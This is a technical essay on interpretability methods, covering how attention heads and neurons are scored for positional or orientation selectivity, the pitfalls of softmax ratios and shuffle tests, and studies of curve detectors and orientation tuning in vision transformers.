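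Many language models track word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each pair of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Phase-Aligned RoPE for Mixed-Resolution Diffusion Transformer* (2025) shows that each pair adds C cos(ωΔ + φ) to the attention score, where Δ is the distance between the tokens and ω is the pair's fixed rotation speed. The size C and the phase φ depend on the content of the two tokens. According to *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025), this content shifts the distance at which a pair adds most to the score, so a head's positional tuning can change with the words used to measure it.

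*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a typical positional curve by rotating a head's average query relative to its average key. Pairs with larger average lengths tend to have steadier angles, so this estimate should work best for the pairs that contribute most to the score.

A rotary head can attend to the token a fixed number of steps back. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) gives such a head the score C cos(g(i − k − j)), where i is the query's position, j is the key's position, k is the desired number of steps and g is the rotation per token. The target at j = i − k is the only token with the maximum score, provided that no whole number of steps adds up to a whole number of turns. However, other tokens can score almost as high. At one radian per token, 44 steps are almost exactly seven turns, so the angle for a token 44 steps from the target differs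 from the target's by only about 1°.

*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) proves a lower bound on the target's attention weight for this rotation speed. The bound guarantees the target 99% of the weight only when the multiplier C is at least about 14 in a context of 5 tokens, or about 59,000 in a context of 100. A head that combines several rotation speeds can avoid most near-ties between the target and other tokens, because a token that nearly matches at one speed usually doesn't match at the others.

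### What softmax does to ratios

Researchers often summarize an attention pattern with a selectivity ratio, the weight on a target position divided by the average weight elsewhere. Suppose the target's score is g higher than the score of every other position, and all the others are equal. The softmax denominator is the same for every weight, so it cancels, and the ratio is

w(target) / w(other) = exp(z + g) / exp(z) = exp(g)

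A gap of 10 gives a ratio of about 22,000, and a gap of 15 gives about 3.3 million, so a 50% increase in the gap multiplies the ratio by about 148.

The ratio can grow almost without limit while the weight on the target barely changes. With n positions and a weight of w on the target, the average weight elsewhere is (1 − w)/(n − 1), so the ratio is (n − 1) w/(1 − w). The table applies this formula to 256 positions.

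| Score gap | Ratio | Weight on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 3.4 | 30 | 0.11 |
| 3.9 | 50 | 0.16 |
| 4.6 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.989 |
| 15 | 3,269,017 | 0.9999 |

With a ratio of 30, the head still gives 89% of its weight to other positions in this context. In a context of 20 tokens, the same ratio corresponds to a weight of 0.61. At the other end of the table, increasing the gap from 10 to 15 moves about 1% of the weight, so it can change the output only slightly.

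The ratio is also sensitive to a single competing position. If one of the other 255 positions has the same score as the target, and the target leads the remaining 254 by 10, the target's weight falls to about 0.50. The ratio falls from 22,026 to 252, because the competing position contributes almost all of the average weight of the other positions.

### Ratios in practice

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses ratios of this kind to search language models for heads specialized in one of six patterns, including induction and attention to the previous token, the first token or the current token. In a sequence such as A B ... A, an induction head attends from the second A to the earlier B and helps the model predict that B will come next. A head needs a ratio of at least 30 to receive a label, at least 50 to join the set of induction heads, and at least 100 to join the set of previous-token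 heads.

The threshold of 50 came from the model Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it reduced induction accuracy to zero. To estimate the noise floor, Xu also computed ratios for random target positions, and their 99th percentile was below 2 in every model checked.

In each of three smaller models, one head had an extremely high previous-token ratio: 27,776 in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, 81,792 in Pythia 160M and 23,634 in Pythia 410M. If the other positions had equal scores, the score gaps would be 10.2, 11.3 and 10.1. The largest ratio is more than three times the smallest, but the largest gap is only about 12% larger than the smallest.

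These values are too large to come from the paper's printed definition, which divides the attention on the target by 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. Attention cannot exceed 1, so this ratio cannot exceed T − k, which is 255 for one target in the paper's 256-token test sequences.

The baseline in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) appears to be measured rather than fixed. For a 51-million-parameter model, the paper divides by the average attention to other positions, which it lists as between 0.003 and 0.004. It also reports that some baseline values early in training were too small for 16-bit arithmetic, which made the ratios undefined. A fixed baseline of 1/255 is far too large for that to happen.

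The measured baseline may also leave out positions that belong to the other patterns. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a search for heads that attend to the current token ranked one head of Pythia 1B first, with a ratio of 9.5, although that head gave 7% of its weight to the current token and 91% to the previous one. Because the prompts were short, including the previous token in the baseline average would have produced a much lower ratio.

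Numerical precision also limits how accurately these ratios can be measured. One head in Pythia 1B has a reported previous-token ratio of 98 million. Even if nearly all its weight falls on the previous token, its average weight elsewhere must be about 0.00000001, which is smaller than the smallest positive number in the 16-bit format that Xu used by default. The head clearly attends almost entirely to the previous token, but the exact ratio may depend on rounding.

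High ratios helped find heads that matter for induction. Xu tested this by setting the output of the selected heads to zero and measuring how often the model's top prediction was correct on random sequences. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads from the same layers.

| Model | Induction heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
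| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing the eight or nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy to between 0 and 0.3% in the same models. This fits the standard account of induction, in which earlier heads record what came before each token and induction heads search for that record.

The effects are large relative to the starting accuracy, which is low. In OLMoE, the control heads account for much of the drop. Control results also varied widely in a related test on Pythia 1B, which removed heads with induction ratios of at least 10. Removing one random set of control heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, while removing eight other sets gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.3%.

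The results are clearer for the 51-million-parameter model, which had learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four heads lowered its accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four control heads from the same layer left it at 85%. The four important heads had ratios between 42 and 95 and gave only 14% to 27% of their attention weight to the code word. Heads can therefore strongly affect accuracy at ratios hundreds of times lower than those of the extreme previous-token heads.

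A head's attention pattern can also look suited to a task when the head doesn't help with it. In the same companion paper on pattern selectivity, Xu gave Pythia 1B prompts that named two people and their cities, then asked where one of them lived. Removing five heads that attended to the correct city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. These heads gave the correct city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much weight as the wrong one, and four of them attended mainly to the first token. For this task, the useful comparison was between the weights on the two cities, rather than between the weight on the correct city and that on an average position.

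All these ratios measure selectivity for a position in the text. A previous-token head with a ratio of 27,776 need not respond to any angle in the input, so its score should not be compared with an OSI. But softmax has the same effects on tuning curves for angles. Suppose a head attends to one of 256 tokens, and its score gap varies between 10 and 15 as the heading changes. The weight on that token varies only from 0.989 to 0.9999, which gives a two-point index of 0.006 if the extremes are at the preferred and comparison headings. The weight on any other token varies by a factor of 147, which gives an index of 0.99. Despite this high index, the head's output can barely change unless the value vectors change too. A report on angular selectivity in a head should therefore give the weights and the score gap as well as the index, and should measure the output separately.

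### Measuring sensitivity to position from the weights

All the measurements so far depend on the inputs that the researcher chose. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, instead calculates a number from a head's query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K. In a model with rotary position encoding, the content of two tokens Δ positions apart affects their attention score through the matrix

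G(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K

where R(Δ) is the rotation for that distance. The number, called ρ, measures how much this matrix changes as the tokens move apart:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖G(Δ) − G(0)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

Here ‖G‖² is the sum of the squared entries of G, and the distances are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length. In the simplest case, where a head uses one rotary pair and the two rows of W_Q are perpendicular and equally long, each term of the average is 4 sin²(ωΔ/2). This is 0.92 at a distance of one token for a pair that turns by one radian per token, but only about 0.01 at a distance of 1,024 for a pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token. A low ρ therefore suggests that a head relies mainly on slowly turning pairs, whose contribution hardly depends on distance.

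Bento compared ρ with an induction score measured on repeated random sequences. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, which is −1 when one always falls as the other rises, and the ranks of the ten strongest induction heads when all heads are sorted by ρ.

| Model | Rank correlation | Location of the ten strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% |
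| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

A negative correlation makes sense because an induction head has to find matching content wherever it occurs. The correlations are strong for a number calculated without any data, but there are many exceptions. Bento describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. Results from four models can support the claim that low ρ and induction usually occur together, but they cannot establish that a low ρ is necessary.

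As a practical test, Bento applied YaRN, a method that adjusts rotary angles for longer texts, to only the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest ρ. This harmed predictions less than adjusting every head. The reported comparison doesn't include a random half of the heads, so the benefit could come from changing fewer heads.

A high ρ means that a head's attention scores can depend on distance, though they may not on a given input. A ρ of zero guarantees that the scores do not depend on distance at any of the distances included. ρ can also count changes that add the same amount to all of a query's scores, which softmax cancels. Bento expects training to discourage such changes because training penalizes large weights. ρ measures sensitivity to the angles of rotary encoding, not to headings or tilted lines. Building a similar measure for headings would first require finding the directions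 in the residual stream that hold their cosine and sine.

### Checking a head's label on ordinary text

A head, like a polysemantic neuron, can respond to things that an experiment never varied, so a label based on its tuning curve may be incomplete. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for checking such labels against a broad sample of text. For each head, the tool shows which tokens attend to which, along with summary scores and the features that contribute to the attention scores and the output.

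One of these summary scores, the induction score, is an average attention weight rather than a ratio. It covers only exact repetitions of a token, so it misses looser matches. For example, one head in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme.

The tool also showed that an existing label was too narrow. Earlier work had described another head in the same model as a "line width" head, which attends from one line break to the previous one and helps calculate line length. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the head also links the parts of long words and the parts of years. For example, the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The query vectors, key vectors and outputs for the three behaviours fell into separate clusters, which suggests that the behaviours are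 distinct. An experiment that varied only line length would have produced a valid tuning curve but missed the other two behaviours.

Controlled experiments can also reveal what we miss by browsing examples. The examples and the feature analysis both suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but varying the year in a fixed sentence showed that it attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Researchers studying an angle need a full sweep of the angle to measure the head's tuning, and ordinary inputs to find out what else the head responds to.

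The attended token may not be the source of the information, even when the attention pattern is clear. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that word, and the later head tends to link places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. An earlier layer could move information about an angle in the same way, so the image patch or word that receives the most attention may not be the one that originally showed the angle.

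## Testing whether a selectivity score exceeds chance

Researchers often score thousands of neurons or heads and then study the highest-scoring ones, some of which will have scored highly by chance. Most selectivity scores cannot be negative, and random differences between responses raise the score no matter which angle they favour. A unit whose responses don't depend on the angle therefore still gets a positive score, and the size of that score depends on the noise, the number of angles and the formula.

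### How high an untuned unit scores

Suppose a unit's responses at n evenly spaced angles are independent random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean contributes nothing to the sums C and S in the vector length, because equal arrows spaced evenly around the circle cancel. Only the noise remains. It gives C a variance of σ² Σ cos² 2θ, which equals nσ²/2, and gives S the same variance. If the noise is bell-shaped, the length √(C² + S²) averages σ√(πn)/2. Dividing by the total response, about nμ, gives the expected score:

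E(L) ≈ (σ/μ) √(π/4n)

When σ, the noise left in the tuning curve, equals μ, an untuned unit scores 0.31 on average with 8 angles and 0.15 with 36. The score with 8 angles is close to the 0.33 of the cosine-tuned unit with responses of 10, 6, 2 and 6. Averaging ten repetitions at each angle lowers σ and so divides the expected score by about 3.2.

Subtracting the minimum response changes this result. The lowest of 36 normally distributed values lies about 2.1 standard deviations below their mean, so after subtraction the mean is about 2.1 times the noise's standard deviation. An untuned unit therefore scores about 0.07 with 36 angles and about 0.22 with 8, however small the noise is.

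A similar bias appears when each observation is itself an angle, such as the heading at which a neuron fired a spike. Kutil (2012), in *Biased and Unbiased Estimation of the Circular Mean Resultant Length*, shows that when n such angles have no preferred direction, the squared length of their average arrow is 1/n on average. For 20 spikes this is 0.05, or a length of 0.22. Subtracting 1/n from the squared length and then multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias from the squared length. But the corrected length varies more between samples, and in Kutil's simulations its overall error was smaller than that of the uncorrected length only when the true preference was weak or absent.

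### Recovering the true tuning from noisy responses

Two-point scores can also be high for an untuned cell, because the experimenter labels whichever angle produced the largest response as the preferred one. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation tuning, with ten trials per direction and noise of 5 spikes per second. Its orientation index, (P − Q)/P, was 0.58.

They then simulated 21 tuning curves whose true index ranged from 0 to 1. They ran 100 simulated experiments on each, with ten trials per angle and noise equal to half the maximum response. For the untuned curve, the measured index reached about 0.5, while the vector length stayed close to zero. The near-zero length is consistent with the formula above. Averaging ten trials reduces the noise from 50% to 16% of the mean, which gives an expected length of 0.05 at eight orientations.

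An experimenter has to infer the true score from the measured one. In these simulations, a measured orientation index of 0.5 could come from a true index anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. A measured vector length of 0.25 narrowed that range to between about 0.4 and 0.8. Comparing groups also took fewer cells with the vector length. Under the simpler of two noise models, telling a true index of 0.5 from one of 0.6 with 95% confidence took 9 cells per group with the vector length and 16 with the orientation index.

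A positive vector length is not by itself evidence of tuning. Mazurek and colleagues avoid this problem by using the vector's direction as well as its length. They calculate C and S for each trial and treat the pair as a point on a plane. An untuned cell's points scatter in all directions around (0, 0), so their average tends to (0, 0). Hotelling's T² test, a two-dimensional version of the t-test, gives a p-value, the probability of an average at least this far from (0, 0) if the cell is untuned. In 200,000 simulations of an untuned cell, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

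Tzvetanov (2016), in a commentary on that paper, argued that researchers should first fit a tuning curve, because a change in an index does not show whether the curve's baseline, height or width changed. The fit also allows an F-test, which compares the squared error of the fitted curve with that of a constant and adjusts for the curve's extra parameters. In Tzvetanov's simulations of direction-tuned cells, the F-test detected weak tuning far more often than the T² test did. The simulations gave the F-test an advantage, because the fitted curve had the same form as the curve that generated the data. Tzvetanov's more general advice, to try several tests before settling on one, doesn't depend on the form of the curve.

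Weak tuning also leaves the preferred angle uncertain. *Bayesian estimation of orientation and direction tuning captures parameter uncertainty* (2025), from the same research group as Mazurek's paper, calculates how well many combinations of baseline, height, width and preferred angle explain a cell's responses. This gives a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single best fit. The distribution of the preferred angle had one narrow peak for a strongly tuned simulated cell but spread over a much wider range for a weakly tuned one. Estimates were poor when only four angles were tested, and the paper treats eight as the minimum.

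Because of this uncertainty, a plot in which a layer's preferred angles cover the whole circle doesn't by itself show that the units are tuned. Under pure noise every preferred angle is equally likely, so the preferred angles of untuned units would also cover the circle evenly.

### A label-shuffle test, step by step

A label-shuffle test, also known as a permutation test, estimates the chance score from the unit's own responses. Mohan and colleagues used one to count orientation-selective units. The test starts from a unit's five tuning curves, one per stripe width, and works as follows:

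1. Calculate the vector length of each of the five curves and keep the largest.
2. Randomly reassign the 36 orientation labels, so that the responses stay the same but their order changes.
3. Recalculate all five vector lengths and again keep the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for B shuffles.
5. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real data, add one, and divide by B + 1 to get the p-value.

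A unit counts as selective if its p-value is below 0.05. Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real order as one of the possible orders, so the p-value can never be zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a test of this form is valid for any number of shuffles, B, but its smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

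Step 3 repeats the choice of stripe width in every shuffle, so that the shuffled score, like the real one, is the largest of five vector lengths. If the noise is independent at each width, the largest of the five averages 1.65 times a typical one, or 0.24 instead of 0.15 when σ equals μ. If the shuffles used only one width, each real curve would have a 5% chance of passing the resulting threshold, and at least one of the five would pass with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Repeating the choice in every shuffle brings the false-positive rate back to 5%. The published formula also applies the same reordering to all five curves, which preserves any similarity between them.

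The same rule applies to every choice a researcher makes by looking at the scores. Someone who reports the best of several layers, or of several ways to turn a head's output into one number, needs to repeat that search in each shuffle.

The test also needs enough angles. With responses of 10, 6, 2 and 6 at four evenly spaced angles, the vector length depends only on which response is opposite the 10. In a third of all orders it is the 2, which gives the original score of 0.33, so the p-value is about one third even though the curve is a perfect cosine wave. No curve with four angles can give a lower p-value, because there are only three ways to pair the responses at opposite angles. Eight angles allow 2,520 distinct arrangements, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.0004.

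### Testing thousands of units

If a layer has 4,096 untuned units and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 205 will pass on average. The actual number can be much higher or lower, because units in a layer often respond alike and so tend to pass or fail together.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model, after randomizing its weights. Some components of the random activations correlated "significantly" with whether 300 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. According to the paper, standard corrections should remove these results.

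The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000012 for 4,096 units. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but reaching such a small p-value takes at least 81,919 shuffles per unit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/4,096. The units at ranks 1 through k pass. If 400 units pass, the cutoff is about 0.005, and we expect at most about 20 false positives among them.

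Mohan and colleagues do not correct for the number of units. This is defensible because they report the fraction of units that pass rather than a list of selective units. But about 5% of units would pass in a layer with no tuning, so that is the baseline for their results. For example, if 30% of units passed and the test caught every selective unit, about 26% of the units would be selective.

Held-out stimuli also guard against this problem. A researcher can use half of the images to choose the units, their preferred angles and the stripe width, then use the other half to compare each unit's responses at its preferred angle and at the perpendicular angle. With 36 angles and σ equal to μ, the best 100 of 4,096 untuned units would all have vector lengths above about 0.32. But on the held-out images, their responses at the two angles would differ by about zero on average, because an untuned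 unit's difference is as likely to be negative as positive.

### Why shuffling is a weak test in a network without noise

Trained networks are usually deterministic, so held-out images must differ from the originals, for example in position or contrast, or the second measurement will copy the first. A deterministic network also has no trial noise for a shuffle test to rule out. When applied to one tuning curve, the test shows only whether the responses are more orderly around the circle than they would be in random order.

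Shuffling a tuning curve across orientations is different from testing for selectivity. A unit that responds at only one of 36 orientations has the sharpest possible tuning, with a vector length of 1. Every shuffle of its curve also has a vector length of 1, so the p-value is 1 and the test does not detect the tuning.

Shuffle tests more often err by overstating how unusual a unit's tuning is. Rotating broad stripes by 5° changes an image only slightly, and usually changes a network's activations only slightly too. Almost any unit that responds to the stripes will therefore have a smooth tuning curve, whether or not training made it useful for representing orientation. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so the real curve looks unusually orderly by comparison.

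Smooth but random curves can pass the shuffle test much more often than shuffled curves do. Shuffling leaves the mean, minimum and spread of the responses unchanged, so for a single curve the test depends only on R² at the base frequency, the share of the variation that one cosine wave explains. With 36 angles, shuffled curves have an average R² of 2/35, or about 0.06, and only about one in twenty exceeds 0.17. If each unit's curve were a random mixture of three smooth waves, with one, two and three cycles per 180° and equal strength on average, about 70% of units would exceed 0.17 and pass. With ten such waves, about 20% would still pass.

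Stricter thresholds don't solve this. In the three-wave example, roughly a quarter of the units would pass even after a Bonferroni correction for 4,096 tests. Rotating the labels around the circle instead of shuffling them doesn't help either. It preserves the smoothness, but it changes only the preferred angle, so every rotation gives the same vector length. A suitable null model has to produce smooth curves itself, as the same network does with untrained weights. Without such a model, a significant shuffle test supports only the weakest sense of "encodes", that the response varies with the angle in an orderly way.

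### Checking for properties that change with the angle

A unit can pass all of these tests by responding to something else that changes with the angle. In *Orientation Maps in Mouse Superior Colliculus Explained by Population Model*, Kuo, Gardner and Merriam (2025) simulated the responses to striped discs of cells with round receptive fields, which have no orientation preference of their own. Cells at the left and right edges of a disc responded most to horizontal stripes, and cells at the top and bottom responded most to vertical ones. Where horizontal stripes end at a vertical edge, the image contains both orientations, and together they can excite a round receptive field more than stripes parallel to the edge do. With much finer stripes, the cells' preferred orientation turned by 90°.

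The simulation reproduced much of what another team had recorded in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the mouse midbrain. Most of the 53 recorded neurons preferred vertical stripes near a horizontal edge and horizontal stripes near a vertical edge. Explaining the few that kept the same preference required model cells with elongated receptive fields. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, found that edges can entirely determine the orientation selectivity that brain scans measure in people.

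Stripe width can affect orientation tuning even away from an edge. *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex* reports that changing stripe width shifted the preferred orientation of many, but not all, neurons in the mouse visual cortex. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* reports that the degree of selectivity also depended on stripe width.

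Mohan and colleagues reduced the edge problem by fading out their stripes and averaging each unit's response over all patches of the image. However, they kept contrast fixed and scored each unit only at its best stripe width, so their count of selective units does not show whether a unit would keep its preferred orientation if contrast or stripe width changed. The square patches could also affect the responses, because their borders line up with vertical and horizontal stripes but not with diagonal ones.

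A stricter experiment measures a separate tuning curve for every combination of the other properties. For instance, three contrasts, four positions and five stripe widths give 60 curves per unit. If the unit encodes orientation, its preferred orientation should stay the same across curves, though the height of the response may change. If preferred orientations were random, there would be an 11% chance that the second curve's fell within 10° of the first's, and a 0.14% chance that the second, third and fourth all did.

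To test whether a unit prefers the same angle in two conditions, a researcher can correlate its curves from those conditions, then rotate the labels of one curve through the 35 other positions and recalculate the correlation each time. Rotation keeps both curves smooth, so a high correlation in the original position compared with the rotated ones is evidence that the preferred angles agree. With 36 positions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or about 0.028. A unit that fails this test does not identify an orientation on its own.

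In a language model, the properties to vary include the wording and which tokens appear. Suppose a unit responds to the word "Thursday" and to no other day. Its vector length over the seven days is 1, yet it may detect only the word. To check, researchers can replace the word with "Thu" or "the day after Wednesday", or ask what day comes three days after Monday, so that the answer is Thursday but the prompt doesn't contain the word. For headings written in degrees, a unit might instead respond to the size of the number, and so respond very differently to the neighbouring headings 10 and 350.

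Individual tokens can also carry much of the information before the model processes them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes linear regressions that predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's activations on their names. The token embeddings, the vectors the model starts from, already gave an R² of about 0.45. Researchers who find a unit tuned to an angle in a later layer should check the embeddings for the same tuning before crediting it to the layers in between.

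## Angle-tuned units in trained and untrained vision networks

An untrained network, with its random starting weights, can provide the null model that a shuffle test lacks. Two recent studies compare trained and untrained networks, one for orientation in vision transformers and the other for heading in object-recognition networks. Earlier work on curve detectors relied on other evidence, including the network's weights.

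### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into categories. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers that respond to curved lines and edges. Each neuron prefers curves of a particular orientation. A curve's orientation has a period of 360°, since an arch turned by 180° becomes a bowl, whereas a straight line's has a period of 180°.

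To find out what drives one of these neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the neuron's responses. The photographs that activated it strongly were reliably curves of the right orientation. But the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its output. The paper attributes the other 45% to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata missed. A visualization of what had driven the neuron showed such curves in many of the images, though 45% is a large share to explain this way.

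Drawn curves gave the team more control. Some simple drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and the curve's colour made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the corners became rounder. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so a tuning curve measured at widely spaced angles may look smoother than it is.

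When the team rotated photographs of curves, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew, but the ten neurons did not cover every orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found features tuned to several of the missing orientations. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both curves. This mixed feature weakened when Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. Examining neurons individually therefore understates how completely the layer represents curve orientation.

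Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, add evidence from the weights. Each curve neuron receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of the same orientation, laid out along the shape of the curve. Its output goes to neurons that respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes. To test this account, the team built a replacement network and set all its weights by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, report that the hand-built curve neurons responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

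None of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* uses an untrained network, but random weights are very unlikely to form this layout. The replacement network is good evidence for how InceptionV1 computes the tuning. The outgoing weights show how later layers could use curve orientation, but not how much the network's final answer depends on it.

### Orientation in vision transformers

Mohan and colleagues showed each network all 720 striped images and recorded its responses at nine depths. They compared networks by relative depth, from 0 at the first block (an attention layer and its MLP layer) to 1 at the last. In a network with 24 blocks, a depth of 0.1 is the third block and 0.6 is the fifteenth.

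Mohan and colleagues measured three kinds of unit: coordinates of the residual stream, MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features. They used the MLP neurons only to follow one network through training. They trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on each block they studied. The training data for the autoencoders were 256 photographs, which they rotated by random angles because ordinary photographs contain more vertical and horizontal edges than slanted ones. This is a small sample, so some features may be specific to these photographs.

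The study's score for a whole layer, the representational similarity score (RSS), is the correlation between differences in orientation and differences in the layer's activations. A high RSS means that orientation accounts for much of the variation between activation vectors, but a layer with a low RSS may still encode orientation.

For example, suppose part of an activation vector moves around a circle as the stripes turn, and a separate part points in a different direction for each stripe width. With the first part alone, the RSS is 0.99. It falls to about 0.40 if the second part is twice as long as the first, and to 0.19 if it is three times as long. The first part, which encodes orientation, is the same in all three cases, and a linear probe could still read the orientation perfectly.

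The networks show the same separation. Mohan and colleagues used linear regression to predict orientation at every depth of every model, explaining more than 95% of the variance even where the RSS had fallen. They tested the regression on held-out images, but every orientation also appeared in the regression's training images. The test therefore shows that the regression works for new combinations of stripe width and position, but not whether it works for new orientations or natural photographs.

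### Differences between training methods

The RSS usually rose over the early blocks and then fell, but where it fell depended on the training method. The table shows this for five 24-block models. Its last column gives each model's benchmark score on nine visual tasks, including classification, object detection and depth estimation. Mohan and colleagues kept each network's weights fixed and trained a simple linear readout for each task. The score would be 1 for a model that did best on every task among the six they compared, and 0 for one that did worst on every task.

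| Model | What it learned to do | RSS across depth | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Give matching outputs for different views of an image | Stays high to about 0.6 | 0.92 |
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for different views of an image | Stays high to about 0.6 | 0.63 |
| DeiT III | Name the category of an image | Rises, then falls | 0.38 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | Still rising at the last block | 0.36 |
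| AIMv2 | Predict an image and its caption piece by piece | Falls after about 0.1 | 0.23 |

The sixth model on the benchmark, SigLIP 2, learned to match images with captions and scored 0.57.

Similarly, the share of selective features was highest in early layers, and MAE kept the most in deep layers. DINOv3 had more selective features than DINOv2, but they were more broadly tuned. Tuning half-widths were generally between 15° and 40°, which Mohan and colleagues describe as similar to those in the primary visual cortex.

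They conclude that the training method matters more than the data or the architecture. To separate method from data, they compared OpenCLIP with MetaCLIP, which both learned to match images with captions but from different collections. This control covers only one method. The models in the table differ in data as well as training, and most methods have a single model at this size, so the conclusion is plausible but rests on few comparisons.

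Their explanation of the benchmark scores is also flexible, since they attribute AIMv2's low score to losing orientation too early and MAE's to keeping it too long. DeiT III has the expected rise and fall but scores about the same as MAE. With six models that differ in many ways, this pattern is weak evidence that orientation helps with the tasks.

Mohan and colleagues also found that, within four families of models, the RSS curves of smaller and larger networks nearly coincided when aligned by relative depth. The exception was AIMv2, whose larger versions have wider layers but the same 24 blocks. They infer that extra width changes what a layer encodes, whereas extra depth does not. But the small and base versions of DINOv2, which they also tested, differ in width rather than depth too (both have 12 blocks, with 22 million and 86 million parameters), and their curves nearly coincide. Something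 other than width may therefore explain why AIMv2's curves differ.

### Changes during training

To see what training contributes, Mohan and colleagues measured the MLP neurons of one 32-block OpenCLIP model at stages from its random starting weights to the end of training. They calculated the average vector OSI and the fraction of selective neurons at each stage, using the untrained network's values as a baseline.

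After training, early and middle layers had more selective neurons than in the untrained network, and deep layers had fewer. The earliest layers reached their final state soonest, while deep layers lost selectivity gradually. Even after this loss, a deep layer could contain far more selective neurons than the 5% expected from the shuffle test.

Untrained units show orientation tuning because random weights almost never treat all orientations equally. Suppose a unit adds up the brightness of four pixels in a square, with random weights of 0.9 and −0.4 in the top row and 0.3 and −0.6 in the bottom row. The left column's weights add up to 1.2 and the right column's to −1.0. Consider stripes that repeat every four pixels, so that neighbouring pixels are a quarter of a cycle apart. As vertical stripes move across the square, the size of the unit's response is

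√(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.56

For horizontal stripes, the two rows matter instead. Their weights add up to 0.5 and −0.3, which gives

√(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58

The untrained unit responds 2.7 times as strongly to vertical stripes as to horizontal ones. A different random draw of weights would give the unit a different preferred orientation, and a layer of such units would have preferences covering all orientations.

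The untrained baseline covers only one architecture and one kind of unit. The comparison between training methods has no untrained baseline, so it can't show how much of each model's selectivity came from training. The study also doesn't report tuning widths or decoding scores for untrained weights. Random units may have half-widths within the range found in the visual cortex, so a trained unit's half-width in that range is not evidence of learning.

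### The link to fine-tuning

Mohan and colleagues also tested whether the RSS could help engineers adapt a network to new tasks. Fine-tuning only the last few blocks may not let the network learn enough, but fine-tuning every block may damage useful early features. For each of six networks, the team tried nine starting blocks, fine-tuning the starting block and all later ones while keeping the earlier ones fixed. They repeated this for nine tasks with five random seeds each, using 1,140 images from eight buildings.

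According to the paper, the best starting block was at or very close to the block with the highest RSS in all six networks. Both peaks were at a depth of about 0.25 for DINOv3 and about 0.1 for AIMv2. In the appendix's comparison with eight other measurements from the unmodified network, the RSS had the highest correlation with performance across starting blocks, at 0.83. The vector OSI and the fraction of selective units did worse, so a score for the whole layer was more useful in practice than selectivity scores for single units.

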